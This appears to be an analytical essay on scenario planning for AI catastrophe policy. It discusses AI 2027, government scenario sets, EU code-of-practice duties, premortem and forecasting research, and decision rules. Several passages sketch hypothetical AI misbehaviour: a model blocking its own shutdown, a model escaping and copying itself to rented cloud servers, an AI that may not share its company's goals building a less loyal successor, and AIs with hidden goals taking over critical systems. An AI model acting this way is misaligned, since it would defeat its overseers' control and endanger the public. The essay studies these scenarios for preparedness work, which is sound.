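| Many users | Tangible | Yes | Hobbyists set a free model to improving itself. One version spreads through badly protected servers and shuts down water companies. |
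| Many users | Intangible | Yes | Models at dozens of companies redesign one another until no auditor can follow their reasoning. |

One of the eight rows describes a runaway model. Most people who write about loss of control would think of that scenario, or of the laboratory whose model blocks its own shutdown. Fewer would think of the insulin scenario, and an official who has planned only for the laboratory will not know how to reach the pharmacy regulator.

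The grid also has gaps. The dimensions for loss of control don't include intent, so the library may not include a scenario in which an employee frees a model on purpose. None of the six dimensions covers speed or geography, although both would matter in the hunt for a runaway model. Using all six would give 64 combinations per class and 256 altogether, which is more than most ministries would read. Keeping the more severe scenario also tilts the library towards catastrophe. Four classes of eight should make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few cells seem to be empty.

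Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a different team would draw a different scenario space. Their trial ratings of what a government would need in each scenario varied about as much within a class as between classes. The trial was small, but if that result holds, the choice of dimensions matters at least as much as the choice of threats.

### Writing one story forward

A grid produces short, separate stories that leave out how one event leads to the next. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a single long story written almost entirely to show those connections.

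Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, without aiming for any particular ending. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out their decisions in an imagined crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. After reaching a bad ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

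For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research so much that progress departs from those trends, and the forecasters thought the real pace could be up to five times faster or slower. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

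The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50 percent. In mid-2026 China starts merging its AI companies around a national champion, DeepCent, and gathers their computers at the world's largest nuclear power plant. By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself, but does not establish whether it would try to. Later that year, Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human and speeds up research 50 times. OpenBrain is not sure that Agent-4 shares the company's goals, and DeepCent is two months behind.

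The company can shut Agent-4 down and lose its lead, or keep using it and risk losing control. In the hopeful ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, Agent-4 helps build a successor that is even less loyal to humans.

A story this detailed has to define its terms. In *AI 2027*, "50 percent faster" means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* also considers a case where research runs 100 times faster. If the cost of training a model of a given quality normally halves every year, it would then halve every 3.65 days until there were no more improvements to find. That would take 18 to 37 days if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years. A reader who thinks they would run out sooner can replace the five to ten years with a lower number.

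AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the group's own story by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind it, because several American companies were close together at the front by early 2026.

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that the aim of *AI 2027* was to guess what would really happen, and that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. For a planner, the bigger drawback is that a story follows one path and states everything with the same confidence. The AI Futures Project itself remarks that it is awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers also can't easily tell which details the plot depends on.

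### Putting a policy into the story

The same group, AI Futures Project, also uses stories to test proposals, as *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes. The writer takes a policy and tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at every step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everybody has already done what serves them best, given what everybody else is doing. If the story works only because a company or a government ignores an obvious opportunity, the writer has to explain why.

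Retraining people who lose their jobs to AI is a sensible policy in the abstract, but in a story where AI takes over all office work, the author has to say how many manual jobs there are for these people and how long those jobs will last once automated researchers start working on robots. Making AI companies legally liable for harm would make little difference in the middle of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain is choosing between a model it may not control and defeat by a rival. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might still help with a narrower danger, such as criminals using a public model.

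The authors found a gap in their plan this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either country had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the scene, they realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking that the other side was complying, and that much of it did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also moved verification up their list of real policy priorities.

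The finished plan came out in July 2026 as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented it as a call to slow everything down. According to one summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, governments could verify compliance because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that they could declare to each other. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

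One reader soon objected that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware that nobody would have declared. The plan's defenders replied that it also slows research on algorithms. But it does not ban researchers from sharing new ideas, and the critic thought such a ban would be the most effective way to slow that research. Barak adds that a company may be able to disguise the training of a new model as ordinary use of an old one, and that very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power. The plan acknowledges that the agreement needs verification, but whether it offers a way to do it is still in dispute.

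The equilibrium test allows for national leaders who act out of pride or on a whim, as they often do. Another reader doubted the test for this reason, but an author may have a president do something foolish as long as the story gives a reason for it and the foolishness isn't there just to make the plot work.

The method also works on smaller proposals, such as the law on one-hour shutdown orders to cloud providers. Say a company reports on a Friday evening that a model has escaped, and a judge signs the order at nine. The providers ask how they should recognise the model. They can't read their customers' encrypted disks, and the company doesn't want to hand over its most valuable file so that others can search for copies. At ten, a provider outside the court's jurisdiction still hasn't replied. About ten minutes of writing is enough to show that the law needs a clause on how to identify a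 model and an agreement with some other countries.

### Sets that include good and slow futures

If every scenario in a set is a disaster, the set can't show the downsides of a precaution when the disaster never happens. Some authors therefore include scenarios in which AI falls short of expectations or turns out well.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a much larger grid than Mengesha and colleagues. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team looked at small groups of factors and removed the combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, which were most of them. Each of these judgments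 matters a great deal, because ruling out one pairing of values for two factors removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations.

Some of CFG's exclusions were simple logic. For example, one developer can't be a year ahead of everybody while the leading American company is less than a year ahead of China's. Others are debatable. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI had already automated AI research, arguing that AI would not otherwise become a big enough security concern, but countries have raced to build many weapons that could not improve themselves. CFG also left out futures in which powerful free models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. This is a fair choice for a study of dangers,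 but a minister who reads only the finished stories could conclude that powerful free models always lead to disaster.

Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts, and their comments changed at least one outcome. The arms race originally led to war, but after the comments it could also end in a long standoff.

CFG's *The future of AI* contains the five scenarios that survived, each with two endings and none with a probability. Plateau is the most instructive for a pessimist because it has the slowest AI progress of the five, yet one of its endings still goes badly. In 2027 the leading company bets on one huge training run. In one ending the run disappoints, investors pull out, and society has time to get used to AI that is cheap, useful and limited. In the other the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. In December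 a group of researchers strips out its safeguards, and hackers then overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes much the same point with scores. It rates five worlds from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Two of the worlds, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, get the lowest score for capability. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 2 because its free models are nearly as good as the best private ones and attackers outpace defenders. The other worlds are Augmented Growth, in which new jobs appear and the economy booms; Transformation Economy, in which AI displaces a large share of office workers; and Take-Off, in which AIs with hidden goals gain control of critical systems.

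The Government Office for Science had used the same method in 2023 with five uncertainties. It removed the incoherent combinations from the 32 possible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. That earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), included "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". The office added "Augmented Growth" in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also allows for a slowdown in at least one of its four scenarios.

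Scenarios in which AI progresses slowly go out of date sooner than those in which it progresses fast. In Slow Burn, AI systems in 2030 are still "limited at producing novel insights". The office published that scenario in June 2026, and Barak's essay a month later mentions an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so AI could still be weak at original work in other fields, but a slow scenario that is already partly out of date falsely reassures planners.

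Worlds like these and the events in a threat library serve different purposes, and a planner can combine them. Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenarios against the five British worlds and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of them, though most did not fit Slow Burn. An official deciding whether to prepare for the insulin shortage could ask which worlds it could happen in and how useful the preparation would be in the others.

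### What Europe asks of AI developers

In the European Union, the largest AI companies can write pessimistic scenarios as part of showing that they comply with the law. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's drafters assumed that the part on severe risks would apply to between five and 15 companies.

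The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to identify a model's "systemic risks" and develop scenarios for each. Companies must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for others. Concentration of power, which Barak includes, as do Mengesha and colleagues, is not one of the four.

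The measure on scenarios is one sentence long. The scenarios must be "appropriate", including in number and level of detail, but the measure sets no minimum and gives no method. A developer could write two paragraphs or something as long as *AI 2027*. A template called *Safety and Security Framework* offers sample wording that companies can adapt, which saves time but could lead several of them to overlook the same risks.

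The scenarios matter because other parts of the code depend on them. Companies must build their risk models on them and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, although a word such as "moderate" is enough. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario, so the test can be much easier if the scenario features a teenager than if it features an intelligence agency. A company may also avoid an outside evaluation by treating a new model as no more dangerous than an earlier safe one, but only if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. A company therefore saves money by foreseeing fewer or milder scenarios, so the EU's AI Office would do well to read the scenarios before the test results.

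### Common faults

Most sets of scenarios favour one threat, usually the one their writers know best. Planners can also favour one version of a threat. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. A quick check is to write down the first three phone calls an official would make in each scenario. If the calls are always the same, the scenarios are probably too similar.

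Authors also forget that people respond. In their scenarios, the AI does something new every week while governments, companies and the public don't react. Barak notes that during COVID-19 governments went as far as ordering people to stay at home, so a story about an engineered virus in which nobody tries anything similar will overstate the deaths. *AI 2027* does better, because the Chinese government changes course and 10,000 people protest in Washington. The British scenarios leave out British policy on purpose, so that officials can add their own and see what changes. Anyone who reads Take-Off without knowing this will think that the government did nothing.

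Some scenarios start too late for anyone to do anything. Mengesha and colleagues divide each scenario into points in time and look for the earliest one at which a government would know it should act, agree to do so and be able to reach the problem. In the runaway model scenario, the company could act within the hour if it watches its outgoing traffic. Its finance department could act when a bill arrives for servers the employee never ordered. If the company then waits two weeks to tell any government, the ministry's first chance to act comes on day 15. A scenario that opens on day 15 covers the hunt for copies, while one that opens on day one also shows why the ministry might want a law requiring faster reporting.

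The last fault is describing a severe outcome without explaining how it would happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI called Sable that escapes, releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computers to find a cure, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of gradually better systems inside believable institutions. His own "hot mess" scenario ends with a country tempted to strike first because it is ahead in AI and robots, but it does not explain how that lead would protect the country from its rival's nuclear missiles. CFG's list of factors suggests that AI could do this by greatly improving missile defences or by hacking military sites and shutting them down. Including either explanation would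 give a nuclear weapons specialist a specific claim to check.

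## What imagining failure does to judgment

Chorev and Predd's case for assuming the worst about AI depends on the claim that officials who have worked through bad futures will be less surprised when one arrives. Hardly anyone has tested this claim directly, since a researcher would have to follow planners for years and wait for disasters. Psychologists and economists have mostly measured things that might reduce surprise, such as how many reasons for failure people can think of, how sure they feel and how accurately they forecast.

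### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* describes a version of the exercise for teams. A leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for air campaign planners. A member who had been silent until then revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

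Much of the premortem's scientific reputation comes from one finding, that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces the figure to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the only research Klein cited. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. A team that lists 13 causes of a runaway model instead of ten may have found three important ones or added three implausible ones.

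Klein's article restated the result as a 30 percent increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The Alliance for Decision Education changed it again in a guide to running premortems, to "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". The researchers had counted reasons, not correct predictions.

Klein later tested the premortem with Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. According to Collins, 178 university students in their 2010 experiment used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group, perhaps because it had fallen further. The experiment did not establish how much confidence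 the plan deserved, and if the plan was good, the premortem made the students' judgment worse.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost about as much confidence as those who did it alone, though with so few students only a large difference would have been visible.

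In the most useful test, which Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The case came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting those the real project team had missed.

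This result comes close to the claim that imagining failure reduces surprise, although it rests on only about 20 teams. The study also did not measure false alarms, because nobody gave the teams a project that had gone well to see how many needless changes they would make.

Finding a risk is only useful if somebody acts on it. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer studied 2,345 people in three experiments and a pilot. The participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad result and gave reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told which kind, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame failure on things outside their control, such as the weather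 or bad luck, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results.

Luck is often the right explanation for a wrong prediction about a basketball game, but it is a worse excuse for missing a health goal. The participants also worked online on their own affairs, with no project manager to collect the reasons and change the plan, which may partly explain the lack of action. Still, a ministry could easily make the same mistake by filling its list of reasons for failure with outside causes, such as a secretive laboratory, a slow cloud provider and a hostile foreign government. For each one, somebody should have to write down what the ministry itself will do.

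Governments also face two risks, according to Miller and Rosenblum (2017). News of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy, and participants may use the exercise to water the strategy down. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That probably made people more candid, but nobody can check later which warnings came true. A ministry could compromise by recording the changes to the plan and leaving out who asked for them.

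### Scenarios and confidence

Planners have long hoped that reading several scenarios would make people less sure of any one forecast. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. After using several scenarios, the students put wider ranges around their forecasts. Schoemaker had no control group, so they might have done the same if he had asked them twice without giving them scenarios.

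Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did have a control group, and their result looks like the opposite. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made participants more confident, and two conflicting scenarios did not reduce confidence compared with one.

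The two findings may be compatible. Schoemaker measured the width of a range, while Kuhn and Sniezek had people rate their confidence in their own forecasts. Someone who has read two vivid stories can accept that many outcomes are possible and still feel better informed. Neither experiment shows whether scenarios made anyone more accurate, and the last of the 50-year forecasts can't be checked until 2046. Meissner and Wulf (2013), also working with students, reported that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. Their students also rated their own decisions as better, but this is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

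Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied the question outside the classroom. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Participants included freight company executives and government planners. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of shippers, carriers and officials similar across groups. The groups worked through their own scenario in the morning and rated the investments again. After lunch they saw all the scenarios, compared results and gave a final rating.

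Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, compared experts' ratings before and after workshops. At the first workshop, held at Washington State's transport department, more than half of the 343 ratings changed. The number of ratings made with the highest level of confidence barely changed, from 158 to 157, because 51 lost top confidence and 50 gained it. At the second, held at an ocean port, 70 percent of 285 ratings changed, and average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

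The scenario each expert read influenced which investments they liked. Of the ratings at the port that changed after the morning session, 47 percent became more favourable, compared with 63 percent for investments that suited the expert's scenario. The other 53 percent became less favourable, compared with 69 percent for investments that looked wasteful in that scenario. So an official who reads only the story of a model escaping to rented computers will probably favour a one-hour shutdown law more, whatever its merits.

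The researchers had no control group here either, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone in the room. Randomly assigning people to scenarios partly makes up for the lack of one. But the researchers counted an investment as suiting a scenario if the people assigned to that scenario voted for it, and then used the same people's opinions to measure the result. Participants also rated the investments after hearing one another's reasons, so some of the change may come from the discussion.

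The experts who most needed to reconsider may have been the least likely to do so. At the port, only 37 percent of the ratings that experts had been certain about changed after one scenario, compared with 71 percent of all ratings. (Some of those experts may have been certain because they were right.)

At the third workshop, held at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Before seeing the scenarios, they chose the least flexible option, paying for specific projects immediately, 65 percent of the time. Afterwards they chose it 50 percent of the time, and they chose one of the more flexible options 23 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. This shift is encouraging for anyone planning under deep uncertainty, but the questionnaire identified the flexible options, so some experts may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. None of the workshops could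 show whether the new choices were better, which will depend on how much freight America moves in the 2040s.

### Better forecasts or better choices

Researchers can measure accuracy for shorter-term forecasts, and the results for scenarios are mostly disappointing. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets and had them forecast the next week. A third of the students saw only the figures. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version. The students without scenarios missed the true average demand by about 17 units, while the other two groups missed it by 24 and 23. All three groups badly underestimated how much sales varied.

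The students seem to have picked whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and ignored the other one. If sales had just risen, they could use the optimistic scenario to explain why sales would stay high. But the researchers had generated the figures at random around a constant 125 units, so a rise did not predict high sales in the next period. This design put scenarios at a disadvantage, because no story could have contained useful information about random numbers. An official may well learn something new from a scenario about AI. But a pessimistic scenario could also lead officials to read too much into the latest evidence, such as an alarming test result, as the students did with the sales figures.

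Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested a lighter treatment on the owners and chief executives of American businesses, most of them small. In one trial, some firms listed their possible sales over the next three months, from lowest to highest, and gave each outcome a probability before making a forecast. The rest made the forecast first. Across 2,480 responses, thinking about the extremes first did not reduce bias or improve accuracy. A fairly literal measure of surprise is how often actual sales fell outside the range between a firm's own lowest and highest figures. This happened about 44 percent of the time among firms that forecast first, and the other firms did no better. However, the treatment only changed the order of two questions in a short survey, and nobody wrote or read a story.

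Scenarios do better when people have to choose a policy. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) had participants recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures, mainly, it seems, because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The researchers supplied that range, whereas a ministry planning for AI has to work it out for itself.

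### How a story changes a probability

Imagining an event in detail tends to make people expect it. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a classic paper, describes a stronger version of the effect. People who had been told how a historical episode ended thought that ending had been more likely all along, even when the researcher had given them a false one. A premortem also starts by announcing an outcome. This may help people find reasons for it, but an official who has spent an hour explaining why a plan failed is poorly placed to judge how likely it is to fail.

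Detail can also make a story more believable while making it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect a suspension, and detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* can mislead readers in the same way because they give reasons for the events they describe.

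A planner can correct for this by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario. The story of the runaway model might have ten. The model gets an employee's login, opens a cloud account, finds the money to pay for it, copies its files out and gets them running. The company misses the traffic, its finance department misses the bill and the provider suspects nothing. The copies then spread to a second provider and to a third country. Each step sounds likely, but if each has an 80 percent chance of happening, whether or not the others do, the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. For the story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93 percent.

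The steps in a scenario are rarely independent. A company that fails to watch its network traffic probably doesn't read its cloud bills carefully either. Each step should therefore be given its probability assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has a probability of 80 percent and each of the other nine has 95 percent on that basis, the whole scenario has a probability of about 50 percent. Multiplying probabilities is also easy to abuse, because a sceptic can make any scenario look very unlikely by cutting it into 40 small steps and doubting each one slightly.

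The 11 percent also applies only to that exact story. A model could escape with a stolen credit card, or stay inside one country, and the ministry would still have an emergency. To estimate the chance of an escape by any route, somebody has to list the routes and add up their probabilities. People who judge each possibility separately tend to make the opposite error and overestimate every one. For example, a ministry that wants to know who would first notice the escaped copies might ask five officials to estimate the probability of one possibility each. The estimates below are invented.

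| First to notice | Separate estimate | Scaled to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The company's security team | 40% | 27% |
| The company's finance department | 35% | 23% |
| The cloud provider | 30% | 20% |
| Somebody outside | 25% | 17% |
| Nobody within a year | 20% | 13% |
| Total | 150% | 100% |

Only one of these can happen, so the estimates should total 100 percent. None of them looks silly on its own, and the official who studied the finance department has probably thought of some good reasons why an accountant would spot the bill. Dividing every estimate by 1.5 fixes the total, but it assumes that all five officials exaggerated by the same proportion. It's better to have the officials meet and argue about whose estimate should come down.

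Philip Tetlock found that imagining detailed scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates. He calls open-minded, self-critical experts "foxes" and more rigid, doctrinaire ones "hedgehogs". LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that foxes consistently forecast better. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, adds that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 percent of the amount that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. But after Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, their probabilities for the separate branches added up to well over 100 percent, and the foxes did worse than the hedgehogs. Foxes are good at seeing how things might turn out differently, and the exercise gave them many more possibilities to take seriously.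 When the total exceeds 100 percent, some of the estimates must be too high, but the total alone doesn't show which ones.

Training can improve forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this in a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to no training, about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, or the same amount of training in probability. The volunteers then forecast political events around the world, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible), based on how far it was from what happened. A forecast of 90 percent would score 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't.

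Scenario training made forecasts slightly more accurate than no training, and probability training improved them slightly more. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged scores of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, where lower is better. The scenario course encouraged people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the imagining from the effect of the warnings. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

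### An order of work for a ministry

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for keeping scenarios from distorting judgment, but the experiments are a reasonable guide to the order a ministry should work in.

Before anyone circulates the account of the runaway model, each official should privately write down the probability that such an escape will happen by a fixed date. For quantities, such as how many days would pass before anybody noticed, they should give a high and a low figure before a best guess. Goodwin and colleagues note that people who start from a single number may stay too close to it when they set the range. After the exercise, the officials estimate again, and anyone who changes an estimate has to say what they learned. Hearing from the cloud engineer that providers barely check new accounts is a good reason to change an estimate, but finding the escape easier to picture is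 not.

The ministry should also use several scenarios, because someone who has read only one can't tell which measures depend on that particular future. The transport workshops offer a good way to do this. Each group works inside one future and rates the same list of measures, such as the shutdown law, faster reporting and more investigators. The groups then compare their ratings to separate the measures that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none from those that depend on a particular future.

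Planners should include at least one favourable future and work it out as carefully as the bad ones. In a good version of the runaway story, the company's monitoring catches the copying within minutes, the provider suspends the account, and one agency handles the case after two phone calls. Writing this version shows which existing safeguard stopped the problem and whether the ministry's new law would have added anything. The probabilities in the good story also need to be multiplied, because ten fortunate steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, have only about an 11 percent chance of all happening.

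Adding a favourable scenario does not automatically balance the estimates, however. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) describes two experiments in which people forecast product sales and a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts, and felt more confident about them, than those who had seen only one. Each group should therefore write down its estimates for its own scenario before it sees anyone else's. Someone who wrote none of the scenarios can then check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100 percent.

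## Turning scenarios into decisions

A ministry that has written its scenarios still has to decide which policies to fund. The table below compares three policies in three futures, using invented costs in billions of dollars. Each cost includes both the price of the policy and the damage it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 20 | 100 |
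| Build general response capacity | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Impose strict limits on AI | 30 | 25 | 20 |

General response capacity means investigators, legal powers and backup systems that would help in many kinds of emergency. Strict limits are least worthwhile when AI progresses slowly, because the country gives up useful products for very little safety.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin compares only the worst cost in each row. Those costs are 100 for doing little, 40 for capacity and 30 for strict limits, so the rule picks strict limits. It would still pick them if every expert agreed that the chance of a severe incident was one in a million, because the calculation doesn't include probabilities. Gardiner's conditions are meant to confine the rule to cases where ignoring probabilities is reasonable. In climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes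 decisions made this way as often too conservative.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available in the same future. If progress is slow, the best policy has a loss of 0, so building capacity has a regret of 5 and imposing strict limits has a regret of 30.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress | Severe incident | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
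| Build general response capacity | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Impose strict limits on AI | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

This rule picks capacity, which is never far from the best choice.

The climate paper *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines regret with ordinary averaging. The researchers average over uncertain numbers within each model of the climate and the economy, and minimise the greatest regret across rival models because experts disagree about which one is right. A ministry could treat AI the same way. It could average over the possible costs of a bank fraud, for which records exist, and minimise the greatest regret across competing views on whether current methods lead to AGI.

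A weakness of choosing the policy with the smallest greatest regret, though, is that adding an option that would never be chosen can change the result. Suppose somebody adds a fourth policy, a complete halt to AI, which costs 90 under slow or fast progress and 5 in a severe incident. Its greatest regret is 90, so it would never be chosen, but it lowers the best available cost in an incident from 20 to 5. That raises the greatest regret for capacity from 20 to 35, while the figure for strict limits stays at 30, so strict limits are now chosen. An official who wanted strict limits could get them by adding an extreme proposal to the list, so a ministry should settle its options before anyone calculates the regrets.

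### When a rough probability is enough

Expected cost weights each future by its probability. To keep the arithmetic short, drop the fast-progress future and call the chance of a severe incident *p*. The expected costs are then:

- do little: 100*p*
- build capacity: 5(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 5 + 35*p*
- impose strict limits: 30(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 30 − 10*p*

Doing little has the lowest expected loss when 100*p* is less than 5 + 35*p*, which means a probability below 5/65, or 7.7 percent. Capacity has the lowest expected loss from there up to 25/45, or 55.6 percent, where 5 + 35*p* equals 30 − 10*p*. Above that, strict limits have the lowest expected loss.

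An official who puts the chance at 10 percent and a colleague who puts it at 50 percent should therefore choose the same policy. Planners often need only a range of probabilities, which can be wide. Including the fast-progress future again widens the range further, because capacity is the cheapest policy in that future.

The thresholds depend on the costs. If doing little in a severe incident cost 1,000 instead of 100, capacity would be the better choice once the probability of such an incident reached about 0.5 percent. A ministry that can't agree on a probability may find it more useful to argue about how much damage an incident would do.

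*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a choice of this kind that the US Congress faced. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so the government promised to share the losses from very large attacks. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme, and wanted to know if it saved taxpayers money.

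The RAND team ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The scheme, which Congress later renewed, saved money across a very wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, they would have agreed with RAND.

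### Robust decision making

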